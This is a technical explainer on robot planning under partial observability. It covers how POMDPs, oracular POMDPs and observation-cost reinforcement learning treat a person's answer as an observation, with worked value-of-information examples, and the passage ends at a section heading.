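# Human answers as observations in robot planning: oracular POMDPs and robot requests for help

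## How a robot plans when it cannot see everything, and what an answer is worth

Researchers in robot planning often treat a person's answer to a robot's question mathematically as an observation, like a reading from a camera or a laser scanner. When the robot is unsure of something, usually its own location, it asks somebody nearby. The answer changes the probabilities that the robot assigns to the possible locations, and those probabilities determine what it does next. The practical motive is to avoid needing a supervisor for each robot. Many robots have relied on supervisors to tell them what to do when they are uncertain, but Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey argued in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (2011) that nobody could provide one for every robot once robots became common. They proposed that robots instead ask the people who already work in the building.

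Those people have other things to do, so a robot would annoy them by asking at every corner, but it may end up in the wrong place if it never asks. To choose between asking and acting, it has to weigh the benefit of an answer and the trouble of getting it on the same scale. The usual framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of acting over time when the true state is hidden. POMDPs came out of operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presented them to artificial intelligence researchers. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) later used the framework to describe an oracle, an information source that always answers correctly for a fixed penalty. Rosenthal and her colleagues extended this work to people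 who may be out of the office or mistaken.

### States, observations and beliefs

The POMDP builds on an easier model, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP the robot sees exactly which state the world is in, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Solving the model means finding the best policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The POMDP keeps all of this except the robot's view of the state. Its parts are:

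- S, the set of states, for example the places where the robot might be
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, with costs as negative rewards
- Ω, the set of observations the robot might receive
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′

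Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. The robot's objective is to maximize the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

A robot that cannot observe the state directly can base its actions on a belief b, a probability distribution that gives each state s a probability b(s). A single best guess is not enough because it leaves out the other possibilities. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It may do well to look for a sign before it goes anywhere, but a best guess of "fourth floor" would omit the possibility that makes the sign worth checking. If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the robot's past that is relevant to its future, so the robot can discard its record of past actions and observations.

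After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum over s predicts where the action has taken the robot. The factor O then weights each predicted state by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

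Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four cells. The third is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise carries the robot west; a robot at the end of the corridor stays put if it tries to go further. At first the robot gives each of the three non-goal cells a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities become 0.1 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.736. The robot can therefore work out roughly where it is even when it does not see the goal.

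### Where a question enters the model

A POMDP does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues regard this as a strength, since most actions do some of both. For example, stopping to ask a question delays the robot's arrival, and driving forward can reveal a dead end if the robot crashes into it. Still, some actions only gather information. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the example of looking at a map, which can greatly change the robot's belief without moving the robot.

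Asking a person works in the same way. A query action leaves the physical state as it was, so T(s, ask, s) = 1, and the update loses its prediction step:

b′(s) = O(s, ask, o) · b(s) / P(o | b, ask)

O contains all the planner's information about how the person answers. The entry O(s, ask, "office 2") is the probability that the person will say "office 2" when the robot is in state s. If the person is always right, that entry is 1 when s is office 2 and 0 otherwise, and one answer puts all of the belief on a single state. If the person is sometimes wrong or does not always reply, the entries take other values but the formula stays the same. The approach appeals mainly because existing planning algorithms can handle a human helper with no new theory. Its drawback is that whatever matters about the person has to fit into a table of probabilities and a cost.

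Some requests for help don't fit into O as neatly. A robot might ask about the state of the world ("Which office is this?"), ask which action to take ("Which way should I turn?"), or ask for physical help ("Could you press the lift button?").

An answer about the state leaves the choice of action to the robot. Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish the people in their model, who can say where the robot is, from a supervisor, who would tell it which direction to travel. Advice about the action can be easier to give, since a visitor may know the way to the lift without knowing what the robot's map calls their location. But the adviser has to know where the robot is going, and the advice may carry less information. If ten different corridors all call for a left turn, "turn left" gives the robot its next move but doesn't help it work out which of the ten it is in. Physical help changes the state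 itself. When a robot without arms asks someone to press a button, the chance that the person agrees belongs in T, the transition probabilities. The work on people as observation providers deals mainly with questions about the state, which are the main subject of what follows.

### The two-office example and the value of information

Rosenthal and colleagues tested their method on a problem small enough to solve by hand. A robot starts in state 1 and can take action B or action C. Action B brings it to office 2 with probability 0.75 and to office 3 with probability 0.25; action C reverses these probabilities. The robot cannot tell which office it has reached, but it must then choose B or C again. The correct action, which is C in office 2 and B in office 3, gives a reward of +10, and the wrong one gives −10. There is a person in each office, and each answered question reduces the reward by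 1.

Suppose the robot has taken B, so its belief is 0.75 for office 2 and 0.25 for office 3. Assume for now that the person is certain to answer correctly. Without discounting, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice | If at office 2 | If at office 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn C at once | +10 | −10 | 5 |
| Turn B at once | −10 | +10 | −5 |
| Ask, then take the right turn | 9 | 9 | 9 |

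If the robot acts at once, its expected reward is 5. If it asks first, it always takes the correct turn, for a reward of 10 before subtracting 1 for the question and 9 after. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it, not counting the penalty for asking. Here it is 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot should ask whenever the penalty is below 5.

The value of asking depends on how unsure the robot is. If p is the probability of the likelier office, acting at once is worth 20p − 10, and a fully reliable answer adds 20(1 − p). If asking reduces the reward by 1, it is worthwhile only when p is below 0.95, so a robot that is 97 per cent sure should turn without asking. The answer must also be able to change what the robot does. If both offices called for the same turn, the answer would be worth nothing even at 50-50.

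The penalty of 1 for asking matters only relative to the rewards. If the rewards for the two turns are multiplied by ten and the penalty stays at 1, the robot will ask until it is 99.5 per cent sure. Designers have to choose the ratio of penalty to reward. Doshi-Velez (2012) describes the same choice in dialogue systems, where a small penalty for each question represents the user's time, and its size relative to the reward for success affects how much the system asks. A discount factor makes asking less valuable still, because asking delays the reward. With γ = 0.95, the +10 arrives one step later and counts as 9.5, so asking is worth 8.5 after the penalty.

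For problems with more than one decision left, the same comparison sits inside an equation for the value V(b) of acting as well as possible from belief b:

V(b) = maxₐ { R(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) }

Here R(b, a) is the reward for a averaged over the belief, and b′ is the updated belief after a and o. A question has a negative R, so it is worth asking only if it leads to better beliefs that increase later rewards enough to make up for it. Over any finite number of steps, V is convex, so its graph against the belief sags in the middle and rises towards certainty. In the two-office example, with one turn left and no chance to ask, the graph is a V shape that falls from 10 at either end to 0 at 50-50. Convexity guarantees that information never lowers the expected value, leaving aside the negative reward for asking, provided that O describes the person correctly. A robot that treats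 an unreliable informant as a perfect one can easily do worse by asking.

Looking several steps ahead matters because one piece of information may be useful only in combination with another. The standard example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues work through. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. After one listen, opening the safer-looking door has an expected value of −6.5. If a second listen agrees, the probability rises to about 0.97 and the expected value of opening rises to about 6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. If the reliability of listening drops to 0.65, the required lead grows to five. The calculation treats each listen as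 an independent sample, an assumption that suits a microphone better than a person asked the same question twice.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

The two-office problem takes a few lines of arithmetic, but planning for a real building is much harder, and faster computers will not remove the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory and no limit on time. The fully observed version takes only polynomial time. They also showed that, even with unlimited computation in advance, the robot most likely could not carry out an optimal policy efficiently while running. These results apply to planning over a finite number of steps. For an unlimited discounted future,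 Hauskrecht notes in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that the corresponding decision problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every case. Planners can still approximate the optimal value as closely as they like by looking far enough ahead.

A plan for several steps is a tree, with an action at the root and a branch for every observation that might follow. If there are N possible trees for the remaining steps, adding a step at the front gives |A| · N^|Ω| trees, where |A| and |Ω| are the numbers of actions and observations. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so the number of trees grows from 3 for one step to 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most of these trees are never the best choice for any belief, and algorithms can prune them. Kaelbling and colleagues keep five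 of the 27 two-step trees. Even so, their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, put the limit for exact methods at a few dozen states.

Asking people questions adds to the computation because each possible answer is an observation, and the number of observations is the exponent in that formula. The question "Where am I?" has as many possible answers as there are places on the map.

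In practice, robots therefore use approximations. Some planners compute values only for a sample of beliefs that the robot is likely to reach. Others plan while the robot runs, searching a tree of possible futures from the current belief and following only a sample of the branches. Lauri and colleagues credit this kind of sampling with much of the progress on large problems.

### QMDP, a shortcut with a blind spot

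A much cheaper approximation recurs throughout the work on robots that ask for help. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it under the name QMDP. The planner first solves the problem as if the robot could always see the state, which is the easy MDP case. This yields a number Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly, with full sight, from then on. The robot then averages these numbers over its belief and picks the action with the highest average:

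a = argmaxₐ Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

QMDP accounts for the robot's present uncertainty through b but ignores its future uncertainty, because the Q values are calculated as if the state will be fully known from the next step on. This makes QMDP optimistic. At the start of the two-office problem, it estimates the robot's expected reward at 10, when the true figure is 9 if a fully reliable answer is available and 5 if not.

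Because of this optimism, QMDP treats every action as if it revealed everything, so it gives no action credit for the information it actually brings. With the 0.75/0.25 belief, QMDP values turning C at 5 and asking at 9, so it correctly chooses to ask. But if the robot can also wait, a useless action with a reward of −0.5, QMDP values waiting at 9.5 and chooses that instead. The robot waits, learns nothing, repeats the same calculation and waits for ever.

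How much this matters depends on the task. Lauri and colleagues describe a robotic grasping study in which a full POMDP planner outperformed a QMDP-based one, apparently because the hand had to gather information by touch. They also describe PLGRIM, a system for exploring unknown underground spaces. It used QMDP for its long-range plans to look far ahead quickly, but follow-up work stopped using QMDP for them. For robots that can ask people, a common compromise is to use QMDP only to rank the domain actions, such as moving and turning, and a separate method to decide whether to ask. In Rosenthal and colleagues' work, the robot takes the best QMDP action when nobody replies.

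The assumption behind QMDP is briefly true for one action, which is asking a question of someone who always answers, and always correctly. The robot then knows its state at the next step. But QMDP still does not account for the fact that the robot may become uncertain of its state again as soon as it moves.

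## Oracular POMDPs: a perfect answer at a fixed price

The oracular POMDP (OPOMDP), Armstrong-Crews and Veloso's 2007 model, assumes the easiest kind of person to plan around, one who always answers and is always right. The robot's only observations come from this oracle. The robot can consult it in any state, and for a fixed cost learns exactly which state it is in. The oracle may be a human or a highly accurate sensor, since the mathematics is the same for both.

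At each time step the robot either takes a domain action or consults the oracle. If λ is the cost of asking, the OPOMDP is an ordinary POMDP with these entries:

- for a domain action d, O(s′, d, ∅) = 1, where ∅ is an empty observation, so the robot learns nothing by moving
- for a question, O(s, ask, s) = 1, T(s, ask, s) = 1 and R(s, ask) = −λ, so the robot learns its state, stays where it is and pays λ

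The assumption that the robot sees nothing for itself is severe, because real robots carry cameras and lasers. It is reasonable when those sensors cannot tell apart the states that matter, as with the two offices.

### Why it helps to separate asking from acting

In a general POMDP, the planner has to consider a different belief for every observation that might follow an action. In an OPOMDP, a belief can change in only two ways. A domain action updates it using the transition probabilities, and the result is always the same because the action produces no observation. A question replaces it with certainty about one state.

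Once the robot has an answer, nothing that happened earlier matters. It then receives no new information until it asks again, so it has no reason to revise its plan on the way. The plan can be a fixed list, such as "forward, forward, left, ask". The value V(s) of being in state s and knowing it is therefore

V(s) = max { Σₜ γᵗ R(bₜ, dₜ₊₁) + γⁿ [ −λ + γ Σₛ′ bₙ(s′) V(s′) ] }

The maximum is over the list's length n and its actions d₁ to dₙ, and the first sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1. The belief b₀ puts all its probability on s, and bₜ is the belief after t actions. If the robot never asks again, the list is infinite and the last term disappears.

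The planner now needs one number for each state instead of a function over infinitely many beliefs. Choosing the list is the hard part, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length.

A question can still have as many answers as there are states, so a search tree would branch heavily. But the branches keep leading back to the same beliefs, each certain of one state, so a planner can store each belief once and reuse it. In *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests*, Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) used this in their planner AEMS-SR. It is meant for agents that have ordinary observations but can also request the full state at a high cost, for example by consulting humans. AEMS-SR searches a graph instead of a tree, which avoids the exponential growth that such requests would otherwise cause. They proved that its solutions come within a chosen error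 ε of the optimum.

### The highest price worth paying

In the two-office example, a perfect answer adds 20(1 − p) to the robot's expected reward, where p is the probability of the likelier office. Asking is therefore better than turning at once when

λ < 20(1 − p)

Here 1 − p is the probability that the robot would turn the wrong way without asking, and 20 is the loss from a wrong turn. Asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking is no more than the expected loss that the answer prevents. This limit is highest, at 10, when the robot considers the two offices equally likely.

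Discounting lowers the limit. Asking is then worth 10γ − λ, and the condition becomes λ < 20(1 − p) − 10(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the limit at p = 0.75 falls from 5 to 4.5, and a robot that is more than 97.5 per cent sure should not ask even if λ = 0.

Since beliefs in an OPOMDP change predictably, the robot can work out before it sets off whether it will need to ask. If each move has a 3 per cent chance of permanently diverting it to the other office, it is still on course after n moves with probability 0.97ⁿ. Without discounting and with λ = 1, it should ask before turning if that probability is below 0.95, which happens after only two moves. With λ = 5, it still does better to turn without asking after nine moves.

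### JIV: values borrowed from the fully observable problem

Armstrong-Crews and Veloso's first algorithm for OPOMDPs is JIV, short for J-MDP information value (J is a common symbol for a value function). It solves the underlying MDP, in which the robot always sees its state, and uses the solution to weigh the value of consulting the oracle against the value of a domain action. In its simplest form, a comparison of this kind tells the robot to ask when

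−λ + γ Σₛ b(s) · max_d Q(s, d) > max_d Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, d)

On the left, the robot takes the penalty λ, learns its state and then picks the best action for that state. On the right, it has to pick a single action for the whole belief, which is the QMDP choice. Because the Q values come from the MDP, both sides are calculated as if the robot will see everything afterwards without penalty. This does no harm in the two-office example, where only one turn remains and there is no later uncertainty to ignore, so the comparison reproduces the threshold above.

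The robot may ask too little when it has more decisions to come. Suppose it has to turn twice, the correct direction is the same both times, and each turn is worth +5 or −5. It is 75 per cent sure which office it is in, asking a question subtracts 3, and there is no discounting. Asking now would settle both turns, for a total reward of 10 − 3 = 7. But the comparison gives turning without asking a value of 7.5, because it counts 2.5 for the first turn and a full 5 for the second, assuming that the robot will know where it is by then. The robot therefore turns without asking. At the second turn, asking is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and turning is worth 2.5, so again it does not ask, and it earns 5 on average instead of the 7 it could have earned.

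The same assumption can also make it ask too much. Suppose two turns are equally likely to be correct, and the robot can stop for a sure reward of 5. A wrong turn ends the task with −10, while the correct turn leads to a lobby and a second 50-50 choice worth +10 or −10. Each question subtracts 4 from the reward. With full observability the lobby is worth 10, so the comparison values asking at 6, more than the 5 for stopping. The robot asks and turns correctly, but it is unsure again in the lobby and asks a second time. It finishes with 10 − 8 = 2 instead of 5.

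### LA-JIV: looking further ahead

Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2008), in *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs*, conceded that JIV is efficient but will rarely find the optimal solution. Their improved version, LA-JIV, adds lookahead. It works through what could happen over a number of steps, so the assumption of free sight distorts only its estimate of what happens after them. Two steps of lookahead are enough to show that asking is better in the example with two turns, while the lobby example needs three.

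A deeper lookahead gives a better plan but takes more computing time. The planner can increase the depth one step at a time, which makes LA-JIV an anytime algorithm. It can stop whenever the robot has to act, and its solution improves the longer it runs.

Armstrong-Crews and Veloso also proved that LA-JIV is a polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning that for any fixed shortfall from the optimal reward, however small, its computing time grows polynomially with the numbers of states and observations. They concluded that OPOMDPs are "easier" than POMDPs in a rigorous sense.

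That helps with large buildings, but accurate plans can still take too much computation. If rewards are at most 10 per step and γ = 0.95, the rewards after step k can still be worth up to 200 × 0.95ᵏ, which first falls below 1 at k = 104. With only two domain actions, there are about 2 × 10³¹ action lists of that length. This number does not depend on the size of the map, so it is compatible with the theorem, but no computer could check every list. A practical planner has to rely on the JIV estimates being reasonable at a much shallower depth.

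The experiments in both papers tested planning performance. In 2007, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso solved a problem with hundreds of thousands of action-states on a new sample domain and vastly outperformed an earlier state-of-the-art approximate method. In 2008, they supported the theory with tests on one benchmark OPOMDP. These results are good evidence that the special structure saves computation, but they provide no evidence about people because the oracle is perfect by definition.

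### The same model without the human

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn how its world works from experience, later arrived at almost the same model while working on other problems. In their version, the "oracle" can be a blood test or a sensor that drains a battery. *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn, 2023) surveys this literature and lists materials design, deep-sea and planetary exploration, and medicine as areas where measuring the state is expensive.

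*Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) calls its version the action-contingent noiselessly observable MDP (ACNO-MDP). Each action combines a control action, which does what a domain action does, with a choice of whether to observe. Observing reveals the exact state for a known cost.

The observation does not use up a time step, as a question in an OPOMDP does. In the two-office example with γ = 0.95 and a price of 1, the expected discounted return from the start of the problem is 8.5 if the robot observes as it arrives, and about 8.1 if it has to arrive, ask and then turn. The first version suits a sensor, while the second is closer to a conversation in a corridor.

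The main result of Nam and colleagues concerns learning. In a general POMDP, an agent that does not know how observations relate to states can never be certain which states it has visited, so it cannot simply count how often one state leads to another. In an ACNO-MDP, the agent can accept a penalty to observe the state. Observing does not affect the transitions, so what the agent learns also holds when it is not observing. Their Observe-then-Plan algorithm observes at every step for a fixed number of episodes, estimates the transitions and rewards, and gives the estimates to a POMDP planner.

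They proved that, with high probability, the resulting policy comes within ε of the optimum after a number of episodes proportional to

S⁵A²H⁵R³ / ε³

apart from logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode and R is the largest reward. This grows more slowly with the number of states and actions than the best earlier bound for general POMDPs, although it is worse in H, R and ε. The comparison is of limited use, as Nam and colleagues point out, because the earlier proofs do not apply to an agent that can choose to see nothing.

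The bound is also far from practical. Their simulator of sepsis patients has 720 states, so S⁵ alone is about 2 × 10¹⁴. They explored for 1,000 episodes instead. With an observation cost of 0.1, Observe-then-Plan earned 0.754 on average, compared with 0.492 for a method that always observed and 0.593 for a general POMDP learner. Only Observe-then-Plan beat the 0.693 that a policy would have earned by merely keeping the patient from dying or being discharged for all five steps.

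The proof counts episodes but does not account for the burden of exploration. At five steps per episode, exploration can require 5,000 observations. That is no problem in a simulator, but it is far too many questions for a robot to ask the people in an office.

### Act first, then decide whether to measure

AMRL-Q, an earlier learning algorithm, shows how easily an agent can misjudge the value of observing. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*. The algorithm learns a value for each action with and without a measurement. They reported that during training the agent shifted from costly measurements to its own estimate of the state.

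In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) traced this shift to a flaw in the learning rule. AMRL-Q updates the values of measuring and not measuring with the same reward and the same next state, then subtracts the price from the value of measuring. Measuring therefore always ends up with the lower value, and apart from random exploration the agent stops doing it, even where the benefit exceeds the price.

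Krale and colleagues' own method chooses the control action a by QMDP. It then decides separately whether to pay c to see the result, using what they call the measuring value:

MV(b, a) = −c + γ Σₛ′ b′(s′) [ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s′, a_b) ]

The belief b′ is the agent's prediction of its state after action a, and a_b is the best next action if it does not measure. The bracketed term is the loss from taking a_b in a state where another action is better. The agent measures when MV is at least zero. In the paper's worked example, the right action earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and the agent is 80 per cent sure which is right, so it should measure if c is at most 0.2. The same rule gives the threshold in the two-office example, where a mistake loses 20 instead of 1.

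The Q values in this formula should include the price of later measurements. If a planner uses plain MDP values instead to save time, Krale and colleagues expect it to overestimate the measuring value and measure too often, as in the lobby example.

Krale and colleagues also proved a limit on how much their method can lose. If measuring were free, an agent that measured at every step and followed QMDP would be optimal. When each measurement subtracts c from the reward, that agent loses exactly Σ γᵗ c. Their policy uses the same control actions and makes the best possible choice of when to measure, so it does at least as well. With c = 1 and γ = 0.95 the limit is 20, which is reassuring only if the task's rewards are much larger.

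No smaller limit holds in general. Suppose the first of two corridors is very slightly better for a robot that always knows where it is, but a robot that doesn't know has to ask at every step there. QMDP sends the robot down the first corridor anyway, so it pays for a question at every step.

In one experiment by Krale and colleagues, an action led to a good state with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a bad one that looked the same. Continuing from the good state earned 1, continuing from the bad one earned nothing, and the agent could go back and try again. Each measurement subtracted c from the reward. An agent that measures needs 1.25 attempts on average, so it earns 1 − 1.25c. An agent that never measures earns 0.8 on average, so measuring is worthwhile up to c = 0.16. At c = 0.1, the best possible average is 0.875. Their algorithm, Dyna-ATMQ, earned 0.86, while Observe-then-Plan had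 stopped measuring and earned 0.81. All the methods stopped measuring at some values of c below 0.16.

On a small grid with holes, where each move had an even chance of carrying the agent two squares instead of one, two versions of the new algorithm earned 0.75 and 0.65, while AMRL-Q and Observe-then-Plan earned about 0.4. When moves often slipped sideways, no method earned more than 0.04.

### Observations that arrive by chance

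An agent that sees its rewards can use them to infer the state without incurring the observation cost. For example, a robot that sees a reward of −10 after a turn knows at once which office it was in. *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (2022) prevents this by hiding the reward the agent collects at each step unless the agent has incurred the cost of observing the state.

*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) similarly hides rewards and reveals only their total since the last observation. In its model, each action a reveals the resulting state with its own probability β(a). To represent paid observations, the paper gives each action two versions, one with β = 0 and one with β = 1 and a price. A β between 0 and 1 roughly models a person who may not reply but whose replies are always correct.

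Everything the agent knows about its position is in x, the last state it saw together with the actions it has taken since. The best achievable value satisfies

V(x) = maxₐ { R(x, a) + γ β(a) E[V(s′)] + γ (1 − β(a)) V(x, a) }

The second term covers the case where the agent sees its new state s′, and the third covers the case where it sees nothing and adds a to its list of actions. Ryabchenko and Mou proved that this equation has exactly one solution and that an optimal policy exists. They also showed that the agent can commit to a list of actions after each observation and follow it until the next one, as the robot does between questions in an OPOMDP.

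They gave a learning algorithm for problems whose transitions and rewards are linear in d known features. Its total shortfall over K episodes grows as √(K d³ / (1 − γ)³), ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches a known rate for agents that see every state. But the shortfall is measured against the best policy with the same limited observations, so the result does not rule out a loss from seeing less.

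In their simulations, the best observation frequency depended on the task. Sparse observations helped when the agent had to swim up a river to find a large reward, because they made it commit to long runs in one direction and explore faster. The agent did better with frequent observations when it had to hold its position against the current.

### Ignoring observations that are free

The value of information can also help a planner save computing time. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) considered observations that a robot receives without penalty but that take a lot of computation to plan for. Their VOI-POMDP contains two copies of every action, one closed-loop and one open-loop. The planner makes a separate plan for each possible observation after a closed-loop action, but treats the observation as empty and makes only one plan after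 an open-loop action. If the planner always ignores observations, the number of possible histories over d steps falls from (|A| · |Ω|)ᵈ to |A|ᵈ.

The planner ignores the observation when

V_open ≥ V_closed − κ · |V_closed|

where κ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. In the two-office example with a free and perfect observation, V_closed is 10 and V_open is 20p − 10, so the planner ignores the observation when 20(1 − p) ≤ 10κ. The tolerance works like a price of 10κ for looking, except that nobody deducts it from the reward.

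Laouar and colleagues proved that the loss over d steps is at most

κ · R / (1 − γ) · (1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest possible reward in a step. The bound is loose. With κ = 0.01, R = 10 and γ = 0.95 it approaches 40 over a long horizon, when the total reward cannot exceed 200.

Their algorithm VOIMCP applies the idea to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. It reduces the estimated value of each closed-loop action by the fraction κ, so the search branches on observations only where that seems worthwhile. Laouar and colleagues proved that if κ shrinks quickly enough during the search, the estimate converges to the optimal value.

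They tested VOIMCP on three simulated problems, including a game of tag with about 1.5 million possible observations, and it earned a higher average reward than all the alternatives. On one problem, a planner that ignored every observation beat the standard tree search. The worst performer on all three was a method that gave actions a bonus based on the entropy (unpredictability) of their observations. Similarly, a robot that asks people for help whenever it is uncertain will often ask about things that make no difference to its task. However, if valuable information is hard to recognize during the search, VOIMCP may keep ignoring it.

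### When measuring does harm

A fixed price for each question assumes that asking has no later effects. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption, which lets the model again include how questions affect the people who answer them. Its example is a health app that can send users a survey about how they are doing. Sending a survey carries no immediate penalty, but frequent surveys burden users, who may then engage less with the app and benefit less from its suggestions. Gao and colleagues call the model an actively observable MDP (AOMDP).

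They split the advantage of measuring into two parts:

{ E[V₁(s)] − E[V₀(s)] } + { E[V₀(s)] − V₀(b) }

V₁ is the value of continuing after a measurement, and V₀ is the value of continuing without one. The second bracket is the gain from knowing the state s instead of having only the belief b. This gain is never negative, and in the two-office example it is 20(1 − p). The first bracket is the delayed effect of having measured, which replaces the price and can outweigh the gain. The agent has to learn this effect from what happens later, since a designer cannot simply set it in advance.

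Gao and colleagues proved that an agent can learn any AOMDP with finitely many states from a polynomial number of samples, provided the reward depends only on the part of the state it always sees. They also point out that an agent may need to keep measuring after it has learned how the world works. If the world is random, the agent cannot determine its current state from even a perfect model.

They tested their algorithm on simulated users modelled on the 42 participants of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Each day the algorithm decided whether to send a walking suggestion and whether to send a survey about the user's commitment to being active. When surveys did no harm, always sending them worked best and the new algorithm came close. When surveys did harm, the best method depended on how useful the answer was. Never asking did best in some settings, and the new algorithm did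 best in others where the user's commitment could change whether a suggestion was a good idea. Dyna-ATMQ, which can learn about harm only through an immediate, observed penalty, generally earned less reward.

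## Asking an expert in order to learn the model, 2005 to 2012

An OPOMDP planner is given every probability in its model and uses the oracle only to find out where the robot is. Designers can often write down a rough model but rarely an exact one, since it is hard to predict how often a wheel will slip or a sensor will misread a corridor. Jaulmes, Pineau and Precup (2005), in *Active Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore used an oracle to improve the model. During a training period, the robot asks a person for its true state and uses the answers to correct its transition and observation probabilities, after which it should be able to act without help.

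Their first idea was to treat the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state and let an ordinary POMDP planner decide when to ask. If each of k unknown probabilities can take n values, this multiplies the number of states by nᵏ. They tried it on the tiger problem, where the reliability of listening could be 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. With a high penalty for asking, the agent never asked. With a low penalty, it asked every time before opening a door, and Jaulmes (2006) pointed out in *Active learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that it never learned how reliable listening was. Only a narrow range of penalties made it ask at first and then stop.

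### MEDUSA: a pool of candidate models

Their second method, MEDUSA, keeps a set of counts α for each unknown distribution. In the two-office example, suppose the robot does not know where action B leads and starts with one count for each office, which gives each an estimated probability of 0.5. If 15 of its next 20 trips end in office 2, the counts become 16 and 6, and the estimate for office 2 rises to 16/22, or 0.73, close to the true value of 0.75. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown probabilities, which narrows as the counts grow.

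The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw about 20 complete POMDPs from the Dirichlet distributions and solve each one approximately.
2. Give each candidate a weight according to its probability, and keep a separate belief for each.
3. Pick a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and take the action that it recommends.
4. After the observation o, decide whether to ask. If the oracle reveals that action a led from s to s′, add a fixed amount to the counts α(s, a, s′) and α(s′, a, o).
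5. Recalculate the weights. At regular intervals, drop the candidate with the lowest weight, draw and solve a new one, and run it through the robot's history to give it a current belief.

The robot only tries actions that are best under some plausible candidate model, so it learns mainly about the parts of the model that affect its decisions. In the two-office example, a robot that has to turn without asking needs to know only that B leads to office 2 more than half the time. Jaulmes found that MEDUSA needed no questions on a space shuttle docking benchmark, because the unknown probabilities did not affect the best policy.

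The answers change the counts but not the robot's next action. A robot that has just been told it is in office 3 still acts on its old belief. This wastes information, but it lets the answers arrive late and keeps the robot from relying on help that will end with the training.

When every probability in the tiger problem was unknown, MEDUSA learned accurate values after 200 to 300 questions and reached the optimal reward after about 2,000. Methods without an oracle had needed 10⁶ to 10⁷ steps on problems of this size, but Jaulmes and colleagues noted that those methods faced a harder task. When only the listening probabilities were unknown, asking at every step worked about as well as asking only when the candidate models disagreed.

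Larger problems required more help from the designer. Tiger-Grid, a navigation problem with 36 states, has over 9,000 probabilities. To learn them, Jaulmes and colleagues made related probabilities share the same counts, for example where a sensor is equally noisy in several places. With only eight separate counts, the model was too crude for the robot to earn a positive reward. The robot did better with more counts, but it reached only about 60 per cent of the optimal reward in the one successful run they presented.

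In *A formal framework for robot learning and control under model uncertainty*, Jaulmes, Pineau and Precup extended MEDUSA so that the robot could also learn between questions. The robot tracks its likely position since the last answer and adds fractional counts for the transitions that probably occurred. It asks a question only if it has lost track of the state, the answer would improve the model, and the candidate models' estimates of the value of acting still differ (or it has not yet asked a minimum number of questions).

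Jaulmes and colleagues tested MEDUSA on a simulated version of SmartWheeler, a robotic wheelchair that had to find a moving caregiver. The problem had 362 states and 52 unknown parameters. MEDUSA converged after about 12,000 steps, during which it received about 9,000 answers from a simulated caregiver. At ten seconds per answer, a real caregiver would need 25 hours. Jaulmes and colleagues suggested that the caregiver could carry a GPS sensor instead. They also attributed much of the total to starting with no prior knowledge of the caregiver's movements or the robot's sensors.

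### Asking which action is right

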